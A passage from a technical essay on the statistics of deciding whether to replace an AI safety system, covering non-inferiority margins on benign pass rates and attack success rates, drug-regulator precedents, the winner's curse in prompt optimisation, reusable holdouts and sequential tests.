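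If a non-significant result counts as a pass, a developer could also improve the candidate's chances of passing by testing it on fewer items. With 50 benign items and the same flip rate, a one-sided test would miss a true five-point loss about 60% of the time.

According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero without testing the entire population. A test can only show that the difference is smaller than some amount, which the developer has to choose.

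### Non-inferiority tests

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the candidate is unacceptably worse, and requires evidence against it. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, sets out the two hypotheses. Written for a benign pass rate, they are

null hypothesis: baseline rate − candidate rate ≥ margin,
alternative: baseline rate − candidate rate < margin.

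The developer rejects the null hypothesis, and calls the candidate non-inferior, if the upper confidence bound on the loss is below the margin. In the example the bound is 5.1 points, so the candidate fails even with a margin of five points (p = 0.054). The normal approximation is rough with only 14 flips, so this narrow failure deserves little weight, but the candidate clearly fails with a margin of three points. The FDA normally uses the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval, which corresponds to a one-sided test at the 2.5% level and gives a bound of 5.7 points here.

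Whether a loss is statistically significant and whether it is acceptably small are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers can occur. With a margin of three points:

| 95% interval for the loss, in points | Significantly worse? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|
| −1.7 to 5.7 (the example) | No | No |
| −1.0 to 2.0 | No | Yes |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.0 to 6.0 | Yes | No |

A system can therefore be demonstrably worse and still non-inferior. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, used McNemar tests and found a difference between the languages for four models. No difference exceeded 4.8 points, however, and all 12 models above the floor passed an equivalence test with a ten-point margin. That margin matches the width of the benchmark's difficulty bands, which is reasonable for comparing puzzles. But a 4.8-point drop from a 94% pass rate on benign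 requests would nearly double the number of failures.

The earlier sample-size formula applies here too, with the distance between the margin and the true loss in place of the difference to be detected:

N = (1.645 + 0.842)² × f / (margin − true loss)².

With a two-point margin, a 7% flip rate and no true loss, a developer needs about 1,080 benign items for 80% power. With the 200 items in the example, a candidate exactly as useful as the baseline has only a 28% chance of passing. The developer needs about 4,330 items if the true loss is one point, and about 480 if the candidate is really one point better. An observed loss of two points fails a two-point margin however many items the developer runs.

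Benign prompts, like attacks, can come in families. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) derives a paired non-inferiority test for clustered data that uses each cluster's totals for the two models. If clustering doubled the standard error in the example, the bound on the loss would rise from 5.1 to 8.1 points.

### Equivalence tests and the Bayesian alternative

Sometimes a change in either direction would be a problem, as when a company moves a model to new servers and may want to show that the model's refusals stayed the same. This calls for an equivalence test, usually the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which Donald Schuirmann described in 1987 for comparing versions of a drug. One test is used to reject a loss as large as the margin, and the other to reject an equally large gain. If both losses and gains of that size are rejected at the 5% level, the developer concludes that the systems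 are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the systems lies inside the range from −margin to +margin.

The 90% interval for the benign loss runs from −1.1 to 5.1 points. It rules out a gain of five points but not a loss of five points, so the systems also fail an equivalence test with a five-point margin. TOST is widely used, although *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* reports little consensus on the best method for testing equivalence. The non-inferiority test suits the benign side of a replacement decision better, because a candidate that handles more harmless requests correctly is welcome.

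Instead of running these tests, a developer can use a Bayesian analysis to calculate the probability that the true difference lies within a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences chosen in advance as too small to matter. The same approach works for a one-sided margin. If every size of loss was equally plausible beforehand, the benign data give a probability of about 95% that the true loss is below five points, 70% that it is below three and 50% that it is below two. These probabilities are easier to use than a p-value, particularly for someone weighing the consequences of a wrong decision.

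The result depends on the prior, meaning what the developer believed before the test. Suppose past updates suggest that the true change is usually small, and the developer uses a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of two points. This prior alone raises the probability that the loss is below five points from 94.6% to 99.8%. That may be fair for a minor update, but it is much harder to defend for a new model. The FDA accepts Bayesian methods as a possible approach, but said in 2016 that it had little experience with them in such trials and asked companies to discuss them early. A Bayesian analysis still requires a choice of margin, because someone has to decide where the region ends.

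### How drug regulators justify a margin

Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades. When an effective treatment for a serious illness exists, researchers usually cannot ethically give patients a placebo, so they compare the new drug with the existing one and try to show that the new one is not much worse.

The FDA distinguishes two margins. M1 is the whole effect of the existing drug over placebo, estimated from earlier trials. A new drug that loses this much of the effect may do nothing. M2 is the largest loss that would be clinically acceptable, and it cannot exceed M1. The trial of reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, compared it with an existing drug that had reduced mortality by 2.6 percentage points in earlier trials, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. The FDA took the 2.1 points as M1 and required reteplase to keep at least half of that benefit, so the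 trial had to rule out an increase in mortality of 1.05 points. The trial ruled out that increase, and the FDA approved the drug.

Keeping half the effect is partly a practical compromise. The FDA acknowledges that demanding more would often make heart-disease trials impossibly large. The European Union's regulator, the EMA, is stricter in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). It does not accept a fraction of the old drug's effect as a clinical justification by itself, because losing a large part of a large effect may be unacceptable. If no feasible trial could rule out a meaningful loss, the EMA wants the company to admit this instead of setting "an arbitrary achievable margin".

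The EMA's objection also applies to safety filters. Suppose a filter cuts the ASR from 40% to 12%, a drop of 28 points. A cheaper filter that kept half of that effect would let 26% of attacks through, and few developers would call it an acceptable replacement. Similarly, the number of benign items in a test has no bearing on how many refused requests users will tolerate, so having only 200 items, too few to support a two-point margin, doesn't justify a six-point one.

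The regulators also disagree about whether a drug's other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA may allow one if the drug has another important advantage, such as fewer serious side effects. The EMA does not accept an assumed advantage as a reason to widen the margin when planning a trial, and recommends testing for the advantage separately. The EMA's position seems better for an AI evaluation, because a developer who accepts a larger benign loss on the expectation that the candidate is safer is relying on an improvement they have not yet measured.

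EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, criticized the FDA's 2010 draft, arguing that the choice of M2 is subjective and often poorly understood, and that meeting M1 should be enough. That would make sense if the only question were whether a new drug works. But a developer replacing a working system needs more than proof that the candidate beats having no system, so they still have to choose M2, even though the choice is subjective.

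The margin can still rest on evidence. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 100-millimetre pain scale, on which patients with lower back pain say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal" once the difference reaches 9 millimetres. A developer could look for the rate of wrongly refused requests at which users start to complain or leave. For attacks, the margin would depend on what a successful attack can do, because an extra point of ASR matters more if the attack yields a usable weapon design than if it yields an insult.

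The FDA's guidance concerns whether drugs work, and it explicitly makes no recommendations on using non-inferiority designs to assess safety. Its numerical conventions, such as keeping half the effect or allowing 10 to 15 percentage points in antibiotic trials, are therefore poor guides to an acceptable rise in ASR. Under the EMA's draft, which does cover safety, the margin should be based on an acceptable increase in risk.

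### Margins chosen after the results

Both regulators want the margin fixed in advance, because someone who has seen the results can always choose a margin that makes them pass. Not all recent AI papers do this. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests compressed coding models on 542 tasks with a three-point margin, and states that the margin was chosen after seeing the data. Its verdicts hold for any margin in the narrow range from 2.6 to 3.1 points. After a correction for testing several model sizes, two of its three reported non-inferiority p-values are 0.051. Readers who would have chosen a two-point margin, or who insist on the correction, could reasonably reach a different conclusion.

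*PRISM* (2026), which studies interventions on models that call tools, adopted a seven-point equivalence margin that a reviewer suggested after the main results were available. All five comparisons passed. A margin chosen that late can support little more than an exploratory analysis, which is how the paper labels this one. The paper also notes that nobody had independently established seven points as negligible.

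*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) preregistered a margin of two accuracy points, partly because a paired comparison on its data could not support a smaller one. This is close to choosing a margin because the study can achieve it, which the EMA warns against. But the paper also advises readers to use a smaller margin if a wrong action is much worse for them than a manual review, and its analysis scripts let them set one.

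A developer who has no basis for a margin can use one part of the data to choose it and the rest to run the test. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) suggests this for claims of superiority, meaning that one model beats another by more than the margin. In the running example, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the drop in ASR is 1.2 points, so the data support an improvement of more than one point but not of more than two.

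### Poor tests make systems look alike

Carelessness usually makes a real difference harder to detect, which helps someone trying to show non-inferiority. The FDA warns that missing data, poor measurement and errors in delivering treatments can shrink the apparent gap between two drugs and lead to a false finding of non-inferiority.

A judge that makes random errors shrinks the measured gap between two systems. If it reverses 10% of verdicts for both, the expected gap is 80% of its true size, so a five-point loss looks like a four-point one. A benign set made up of easy questions has a similar effect, and adding more easy questions only makes the false finding that nothing got worse more convincing.

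The EMA's preferred solution, where ethics allow it, is a trial with three arms: the new drug, the existing drug and a placebo. If the existing drug doesn't beat the placebo by roughly the expected amount, the trial was too insensitive to compare the two drugs. AI developers, who face no such ethical obstacle, can include a deliberately overcautious version of the baseline and check that its benign pass rate falls by about as much as expected. If it doesn't, the evaluation is too insensitive to show that the candidate lost nothing.

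### A decision rule with two parts

Putting the attack and benign sides together gives an adoption rule with two conditions:

1. The attack test shows that the candidate's ASR is lower than the baseline's.
2. The non-inferiority test shows that the candidate's benign pass rate is lower by less than the margin.

The developer adopts the candidate only if both tests succeed, each at its own 5% level. When a new drug's advantage over the old one is on a measure other than efficacy, the EMA similarly recommends showing first that the drug works and then that it is superior on that measure.

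The developer can run both tests at the 5% level without a multiplicity correction, meaning a stricter threshold for each, because the candidate must pass both to be adopted. If the candidate is no safer, it passes the attack test at most 5% of the time, and if it loses too much usefulness, it passes the benign test at most 5% of the time. The chance of a wrong adoption is therefore at most 5% in either case, whatever the other test shows. A correction is needed when success on any one test would support a claim, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. The FDA warns about this in trials that test several outcomes. The developer would need a correction to announce whichever of the two results came out well as a finding in its own right.

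Requiring a candidate to pass both tests lowers power, since a good candidate now has two chances to fail. If the attack and benign items are unrelated, the probabilities of passing multiply, so two tests with 80% power each give 64% overall. To get back to 80%, each test needs about 89% power, which takes roughly 36% more items. For a two-point margin, the number of benign items needed rises from about 1,080 to 1,470.

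Suppose a candidate truly lowers the ASR by five points and loses no usefulness. With the example's 200 attack and 200 benign items, it has a 69% chance of passing the attack test. With a two-point benign margin, its chance of passing both the attack and benign tests is about 19%, so the rule would reject this better system about four times out of five. With a five-point margin, its chance of passing both is 58%.

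The actual candidate passes the attack test, with a one-sided exact p-value of 0.026, but fails the benign test at any margin of five points or less, so the developer should not adopt it on this evidence. The candidate may still be as useful as the baseline, but 200 benign items were too few to rule out a loss of usefulness. In the next round of testing, adding more benign items would help more than repeating the attacks.

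### When attacks already rarely succeed

The first condition becomes impossible to meet as the baseline improves. If only two of 200 attacks succeed against the baseline, even a perfect candidate produces just two flips in its favour, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.25. A significant result needs at least five flips, all in the candidate's favour, so at least 2.5% of the attacks must succeed against the baseline. Below that rate, the developer has to find harder attacks, use many more of them, or settle for showing that the ASR did not rise by much.

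If we settle for showing non-inferiority, we can express the margin in absolute or relative terms. A rise of one percentage point in ASR is fairly small when the baseline is 12%, but it doubles the number of successful attacks when the baseline is 1%. A relative margin, such as a rise of at most a fifth, scales with the baseline.

The FDA gives a similar example of a treatment that prevents a quarter of bad outcomes. It lowers the rate of bad outcomes by 20 percentage points when 80% of untreated patients have one, but by only five points when 20% do. A 20-point margin based on the first group would exceed the treatment's whole effect in the second. Because deaths from heart attacks were falling, the FDA switched to ratios for later clot-dissolving drugs. For one of them, tenecteplase, the trial had to show that mortality was less than 1.14 times that of the existing drug, and the upper confidence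 limit on the ratio was 1.104.

Relative margins require many attacks to test when rates are low. With a baseline ASR of 1%, a 20% relative increase is 0.2 percentage points. If 1% of attacks change outcome, ruling out that increase with 80% power takes about 15,500 attacks. If the baseline ASR is zero, the ratio is undefined, so the developer can only set an absolute ceiling. Even then, zero successes in 200 independent attacks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

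Relative figures also depend on which outcome the developer counts, so a developer can make a loss look smaller by choosing which one to report. The two-point benign loss in the example is a 2% fall in the pass rate, from 94% to 92%, but a one-third rise in failed requests, from 6% to 8%.

The best argument for absolute margins is that harm depends on the number of successful attacks. At a million attempts a month, one extra percentage point means 10,000 more successes, whether the attack success rate (ASR) was 1% or 40% before. But an ASR measured on a test set depends heavily on how hard the attacks are, so its absolute value may be a poor guide to the rate in real use. The ratio between two systems' ASRs is more likely to hold from one set of attacks to another. For sufficiently dangerous attacks, it makes sense to require the candidate to meet both a limit on the ratio and an absolute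 ceiling on the ASR.

### Small losses over many releases

Any margin above zero allows some deterioration, and each adopted candidate becomes the next baseline. With a two-point margin, five successive releases could each be non-inferior to the one before and together lower the benign pass rate from 94% to 84%. Statisticians who work on drug trials call this biocreep. With 1,080 benign items, a candidate whose true pass rate is one point below the baseline's passes a non-inferiority test with that margin about a third of the time, so even a developer acting in good faith who keeps producing such candidates will soon get one through.

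Setting the margin to zero would stop the decline, but it would turn the non-inferiority test into a superiority test. A candidate exactly as useful as the baseline would pass only 5% of the time, so almost no safety improvements would reach users.

A better approach is to keep a fixed reference system and test every candidate against it, using one margin for the total loss. A candidate that is two points worse than the reference then fails about 95% of the time, even if it is only slightly worse than its predecessor. The developer can still compare the candidate with the current baseline to see whether the ASR improved. Similarly, the FDA requires the existing drug in a non-inferiority trial to have a well-defined effect, ideally established in trials against placebo.

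A fixed reference also has drawbacks. The developer has to keep an old model running, which may be impossible if an outside provider retires it. The developer also has to rerun that model alongside each candidate instead of reusing its old scores, because the items, the judge and the surrounding software will have changed. As later candidates become less similar to the reference, the two will disagree on more items. If the flip rate rises from 7% to 15%, the number of items needed for a two-point margin rises from about 1,080 to 2,320.

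The reference eventually has to change, because users come to expect more than an old model can do. The developer can replace it with a newer system once that system has proved superior on the benign items. Replacing it with one that was only non-inferior would let the losses accumulate again.

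## Statistical theory: choosing among many candidates and stopping early

The tests so far assume one candidate, one evaluation and one decision at the end. But a developer may try ten system prompts, filters or model checkpoints and keep the one with the lowest attack success rate (ASR), or let an optimisation program do this hundreds of times. The developer may also watch the scores and stop once the result looks clear. Either practice raises the false-alarm rate above the rate calculated for a single test.

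### The winner's curse

In the running example, a candidate no safer than the baseline has a 20% chance of looking more than two points safer. Suppose a developer tries ten such candidates, each against its own baseline run on its own items, so that the errors are independent. The chance that at least one looks more than two points safer is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. On average, the candidate with the best score will look about 3.6 points safer than it is, because the largest of ten independent normal errors averages 1.54 standard errors above zero, and the standard error here is 2.3 points. Although each score is right on average, picking the best one favors candidates whose errors made them look safer. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

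More often, developers run the baseline once and compare every candidate with that run, so all the comparisons share the baseline's error. If every pair of systems is equally correlated, this shared error makes up half the variance of each candidate's measured difference from the baseline, and only the other half can make one candidate look better than another.

| Equal candidates tried | At least one clears 2 points, separate baselines | Best looks too good by | At least one clears 2 points, shared baseline | Best looks too good by |
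|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 points | 20% | 0 points |
| 5 | 67% | 2.7 points | 48% | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 89% | 3.6 points | 61% | 2.6 points |
| 50 | over 99% | 5.3 points | 83% | 3.7 points |

Sharing a baseline lowers the average inflation, but the candidates tend to look good or bad together. If the single baseline run is 1.7 points too high, which is one standard deviation of the shared error, about four of the ten equal candidates will clear the tolerance. A developer could easily mistake these four results for independent evidence that the new approach works.

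Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in programs that repeatedly rewrite a model's instructions and keep any rewrite that scores better. Their formula for a fresh set of items is

expected overstatement = (1 − h) × σ × κ,

where σ is the spread of the candidates' measured gains, h is the share of that variance due to real differences between them, and κ is the average maximum of that many standard normal draws (1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for 16). The curse is therefore worst when the candidates barely differ. In their data, errors specific to each candidate made up 44% to 60% of the noise variance, close to the half assumed in the table.

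These programs reuse the same items round after round, which the formula doesn't cover. In preregistered runs on classification and mathematics tasks, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the program selected on 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it selected on 256. The popular prompt optimiser GEPA had the same problem. When Hu and Tang gave it 16 validation items and started it from an already optimised program, its validation scores rose by 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

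A developer can compare the best candidate's gain with the gain that selection alone would produce. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) did this for a GEPA run in which the best of nine candidates gained 1.3 points on 100 questions. If none of the nine had a real advantage, the median best gain would be 2.6 points, so the observed gain is very weak evidence of improvement. The paper also gives a figure of 3.8 points, but it comes from an approximation that Hu and Tang warn is much too high for small numbers of candidates. In the same paper, one accepted edit gained 0.8 points on the selection items but lost 6.2 on the test items.

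Choosing by ASR alone does not inflate the winner's measured benign pass rate, because luck on the attacks is unrelated to luck on separate benign items. But it favours candidates that refuse more, so the winner's true benign pass rate may be lower than the baseline's. If the developer first discards every candidate with a poor measured benign pass rate, the remaining candidates' measured rates will be inflated.

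### Correcting, confirming and rerunning

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of candidates. With ten candidates, each must pass at 0.5% instead of 5%, and the required drop in the running example rises from 3.9 points to 6.0. If the example's candidate was the best of ten, its one-sided p-value of 0.026 becomes 0.26 after correction. Dunnett's test, designed for comparing several treatments with one control, accounts for the shared baseline and lowers the required drop slightly, to 5.7 points.

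The correction has to count every candidate the developer tried, including those dropped early. It also reduces statistical power. A candidate with a true five-point advantage would pass a single test 69% of the time, but only 33% after a Bonferroni correction for ten candidates. A candidate that passes will still have an inflated score, because the correction changes the threshold without adjusting the estimate.

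A fresh confirmation set fixes both the test and the estimate:

1. Choose the winner on the selection items and make no further changes to it.
2. Run the winner and the baseline on new items that played no part in the choice.
3. Test this one difference at the ordinary 5% level, and report the gain on the new items only.

Rerunning the winner on the old items would remove only part of the inflation. With the split assumed earlier (item noise of 0.03 and response noise of 0.08), about 1.0 of the 3.6 points would remain, because the old items also happened to favour the winner. The baseline needs rerunning too. When at least one of ten equal candidates has cleared the tolerance against a shared baseline run, that run made the baseline look about 0.9 points worse than it is, on average, and reusing its score would carry this error into the confirmation.

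Where possible, the new items should be added to the existing ones rather than split off from them. Suppose one of the ten candidates has a five-point advantage, the other nine have none, and the errors are independent. If the developer selects a candidate on 100 of the 200 attacks and confirms it on the other 100, the good candidate is selected about half the time and then passes confirmation 44% of the time, so the procedure succeeds about 23% of the time. Using all 200 attacks with a Bonferroni correction succeeds 33% of the time. Hu and Tang tested such a split inside their rewriting programs, and its final result was 1.6 points lower than that of keeping every apparent improvement, although the gap could be chance.

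They got their best results by using fresh items only for reporting. Scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the nominal budget of a 16-item run. An error of 5.7 points is still larger than the improvement in the running example. They estimate that resolving gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

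Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a more elaborate method, SIREN, in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. It freezes a shortlist of prompts after the search, then splits a separate pool of items in two many times. For each split, it weights the prompts by their scores on one part and evaluates the weighted mix on the other. In 44 comparisons on mathematics questions after a random search, the best prompt's raw score was 3.1 points too high on average. Using that score to judge whether the tuned system was better than the default gave the correct result 21 times, compared with 42 times using SIREN.

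This comparison favours SIREN because the reference value was the performance of SIREN's own weighted mix of prompts. At the setting used, two prompts scoring 30% and 40% would get weights of about 47% and 53%, so SIREN estimates something close to the shortlist's average performance. A developer who plans to deploy one prompt needs an estimate for that prompt, which a single fresh test provides.

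### The Ladder

A confirmation set works as intended only once. If the winner fails and the developer uses the result to design another candidate, the confirmation set becomes part of the search. Machine-learning competitions have the same problem, because entrants resubmit after seeing their scores on a hidden test set.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, address it by limiting what the entrant sees. Adapted to an ASR, their algorithm works like this:

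1. Fix a step size, such as three points, and record the baseline's ASR as the best so far.
2. Score each new candidate without showing anyone the result.
3. If its ASR is below the recorded best by more than the step, record it as the new best and publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

The developer never sees small differences and so cannot tune candidates to them. Blum and Hardt prove that after k submissions on n items, the error in the recorded best score is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the developer uses the earlier answers. With ordinary published scores, an attacker can produce an error of order √(k/n), which grows much faster with the number of submissions. The proof assumes that the items are independent draws from one population, but items from the same attack family are not independent. The bound covers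 only the best score so far, so there is no estimate for candidates that fail to improve on it.

The Ladder's bound is too loose for a typical safety evaluation. When ten candidates are chosen before anyone sees the data, a standard bound guarantees with 95% confidence that all ten scores are within five percentage points of their true values, using about 1,200 items. When each candidate may depend on earlier answers, the Ladder's theorem requires more than 200,000 items for the same accuracy.

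Blum and Hardt also give a practical version that sets the step to one standard error of the paired difference. This is roughly a one-sided test at the 15% level, and they describe its use as heuristic. In the running example, if errors are independent, at least one of ten equal candidates would clear this step 82% of the time. The practical version limits how far a published record can drift, but it is too lenient for deciding which system to deploy.

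The paper's experiments test the Ladder for that narrower purpose. In a simulated attack, an entrant submits thousands of random guesses at 4,000 hidden labels, keeps the guesses that scored well, and combines them by majority vote. Ordinary scoring rated the combined guess far better than chance, though it was useless on other data, while the Ladder's score stayed close to the truth. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, the Ladder barely changed the rankings, but those entrants had hardly overfitted anyway.

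The protection weakens if several teams or optimisers share one set of attacks but each has its own Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm called Thresholdout. The developer can study one set of items freely but can query a second, reserved set only through Thresholdout. For each candidate, the algorithm compares the average scores on the two sets. If the difference is within a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the score on the first set, so the developer learns almost nothing about the reserved set. Otherwise, it returns the reserved score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops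 returning scores.

The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the reserved set, as long as the number of disagreements grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this cap on bad hypotheses as the method's main limit. For a safety evaluation, the required sample size is a bigger obstacle. With the theorem's stated constants, answering ten queries to within five percentage points, with a budget of one disagreement, would take about four million reserved items. The theorem again assumes that the items are independent.

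A second method in the paper, SparseValidate, is much easier to use. It returns only yes or no, and its guarantee comes from counting the possible histories of answers. Suppose a developer tests candidates on reserved attacks, sees only "fail" each time, and stops at the first pass. Before the tenth test, the only possible history is nine failures, so the reserved attacks can influence the tenth candidate's design only through those failures. Testing up to ten candidates at the 0.5% level keeps the chance of any false pass at or below 5%, even though the developer designs each one after the previous one fails. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer reads the scores or responses, which can be tempting when a candidate fails narrowly.

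### Looking before the end

Suppose a developer plans to run 200 attacks, but tests the difference after every 40 and stops at the first two-sided p-value below 0.05. With these five looks, the developer will find a "significant" difference between two equally safe systems about 14% of the time. Each look is another chance for a false positive, and stopping prevents later data from correcting it. With unlimited looks, a false positive is eventually certain.

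Group sequential tests, which medical researchers have long used, account for a planned number of looks at the data. Pocock's version uses the same stricter threshold at each look. With five looks, the difference has to exceed 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96, so after all 200 attacks the required drop is 5.7 points instead of 4.6. The O'Brien–Fleming version requires very strong evidence at early looks, but its final threshold is about 2.04, close to the usual 1.96.

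When attacks rarely work, it is hard to show early that a candidate is safer than the baseline. After 40 attacks, Pocock's threshold requires the attack success rate (ASR) to drop by 12.7 percentage points, which is more than the baseline's entire ASR. Early looks are more useful for abandoning a candidate that is doing badly. A candidate that crosses an early threshold has usually been lucky, so its measured improvement will be larger than its true improvement.

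*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies Pocock's method to language-model evaluation. The evaluator runs items in batches and stops when the difference is significant, falls within an equivalence margin, or further testing looks futile. On results for 206 vision-language models, stopping once the interval for a model's score reached ±2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation cost. That figure is for scoring one model at a time, and stopping early will save less when comparing similar systems. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of efficient evaluation, notes that comparing models with similar performance may require almost the full benchmark.

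### Wald's sequential test and the Stockfish chess engine

The statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), published in 1945, lets the developer check after every item. It compares two specific hypotheses. For the running example, one could be that the systems are equal, so that each flip favours the candidate with probability 0.5, and the other that the probability is 0.7. With 11% of attacks flipping, 0.7 corresponds to a 4.4-point drop in ASR. After each flip, the developer calculates

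likelihood ratio = (0.7/0.5)^(flips for the candidate) × (0.3/0.5)^(flips against it).

The developer accepts the candidate if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and rejects it if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), where α is the allowed chance of a false acceptance and β is the allowed chance of missing a real improvement. With α at 5% and β at 20%, these limits are 16 and 0.21. In the example, 16 flips favour the candidate and six go against it, which gives a ratio of 10.2. The developer should therefore keep testing, unless the ratio crossed a limit earlier. Two more flips in the candidate's favour would raise the ratio above 16, and the developer would accept the candidate.

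This test needs an average of about 15 flips if the systems are equal and 23 if the 0.7 hypothesis is true, according to Wald's approximations. A fixed test with the same error rates needs about 37. At an 11% flip rate, the sequential test takes roughly 140 or 210 attacks on average, and the fixed test takes 330. An individual run can take much longer than average, particularly if the truth lies between the two hypotheses.

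The open-source chess engine Stockfish tests a long stream of proposed changes this way. Its testing system, Fishtest, plays each one against the current version and accepts or rejects it with a generalised SPRT. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, this version of the test replaces unknown quantities in the two hypotheses with the values that best fit the games played so far. Draws have a similar role to items on which two AI systems tie.

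The choice of hypotheses affects how long a test runs. In the forum post *sprt and margin of error*, Linscott explains that Fishtest's settings suit small improvements. He was replying to someone who had used Stockfish's limits of −1.5 and +4.5 Elo (the rating scale for chess strength) to compare a program with a deliberately weakened copy. The test ran until the score was 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws, when the lead was already over seven times the usual 95% margin. It took this long because the two hypotheses were so close together that each win added little evidence for one over the other. A safety developer who sets the hypotheses a fraction of a point apart will likewise wait a long time to accept an obvious improvement.

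Stockfish developers can also test every proposed change on new games, an advantage that safety developers lack. Even so, a 5% error rate applies to each change separately, so a hundred useless changes would yield about five false acceptances.

### Tests that stay valid at any stopping time

Newer tests let the developer stop at any time, for any reason, without planning in advance when to check the results. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses one to decide whether an AI agent should keep a proposed change to its own prompt. The evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets half of the current total that the next flip will favour the candidate. A flip in its favour multiplies the total by 1.5, and a flip against it multiplies the total by 0.5. If the candidate is no better, these bets make no profit on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 units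 is at most 1 in 20. The agent keeps the change if the total reaches 20 and discards it if the items run out first.

These multipliers are the likelihood ratios in Wald's test for a 75% chance that a flip favours the candidate, so PACE is an SPRT without the lower limit. In the running example, the total ends at 1.5^16 × 0.5^6, or 10.3. The candidate passes a fixed one-sided test at the 5% level, but it passes this one only if the flips came in an order that took the total to 20 earlier. PACE has less power than the fixed test because it allows stopping at any time.

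Staking half the total each time also makes small improvements very hard to detect. The total tends to shrink unless at least 63% of flips favour the candidate, which at an 11% flip rate means a drop of about 2.9 points. A real two-point improvement would usually go undetected, however many attacks the developer ran. Smaller stakes would help. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), an evaluation of how models read financial charts, adjusts its stakes to the size of the effect as results arrive. It also bets on whole groups of related items, because shuffling their order doesn't make them independent. It makes sense to bet on families of attacks as groups for the same reason.

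*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) extends sequential testing to deciding whether an update made a model better, worse or unchanged within a tolerance, when human labelling is the main expense. AI judges can replace some human labels, but the paper cites a result that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can save at most half of them.

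In ZayxShawn's experiments, small Qwen models revised their prompts using 40 test questions. When the possible changes included one large real improvement, keeping every change that appeared to help led to about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of those were not real improvements. PACE kept only the real one and used about 18% fewer evaluations. A fixed-size paired test made equally good decisions, so the only benefit of PACE's sequential testing was needing fewer evaluations. Each setting had only three to five runs, and the guarantee covers each proposed change separately, not the whole run.

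Hu and Tang found much less benefit from strict acceptance rules. On a question-classification task, requiring a significant McNemar test lowered two models' scores by 7.4 and 12.3 points compared with keeping every apparent gain. The results probably differ mainly because of the size of the real improvements. ZayxShawn's main experiment had an improvement of more than 50 points, which even 40 questions can detect, while a strict test on a few dozen items will miss most ordinary gains. Keeping every apparent gain is a reasonable way to search when a later round can undo a mistake. But the final winner still needs a strict test on fresh items before it replaces a deployed safety system, because a mistake at that stage reaches users.

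## Simulations with a known truth: what small samples do to intervals and tests

Several of the intervals and tests described so far are approximations. A real evaluation cannot show how good they are, because nobody knows the system's true attack success rate (ASR). A simulation can, because the researcher chooses the truth:

1. Set a true rate, or a true difference between two systems.
2. Generate a set of random verdicts from it.
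3. Apply the method as if the truth were unknown.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often the interval contains the truth, or how often the test gives the wrong answer.

A method's coverage is the share of its intervals that contain the truth. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. If it has 80%, it misses the truth four times as often as it should.

The simplest case can be calculated by hand. Suppose the true ASR is 1% and the developer runs 100 attacks. There is a 37% chance that all of them fail, in which case the estimated standard error is zero and the usual 95% interval, based on the normal approximation, is a single point at 0%. Mainly for this reason, the interval contains the true ASR only 63% of the time.

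### Intervals for one system's rate

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on simulated benchmarks. By the central limit theorem (CLT), averages of many independent results follow an approximately normal distribution. The researchers drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each one they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 data sets in total. Five repetitions with different random seeds gave almost the same coverage.

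With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true value in only 92.5% of simulations, and coverage was lower with fewer questions. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed verdicts many times and measures how much the average varies, also had coverage below 95%. If all 20 verdicts in a test are the same, every resample is identical, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, as does the normal interval.

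Two other methods, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval, did well. The Wilson interval contains every rate θ for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n) of θ. Because it uses the standard error implied by each possible true rate, it doesn't shrink to zero width when the observed rate is zero. The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible. Combining that prior with the data gives a Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures) distribution for the true rate, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

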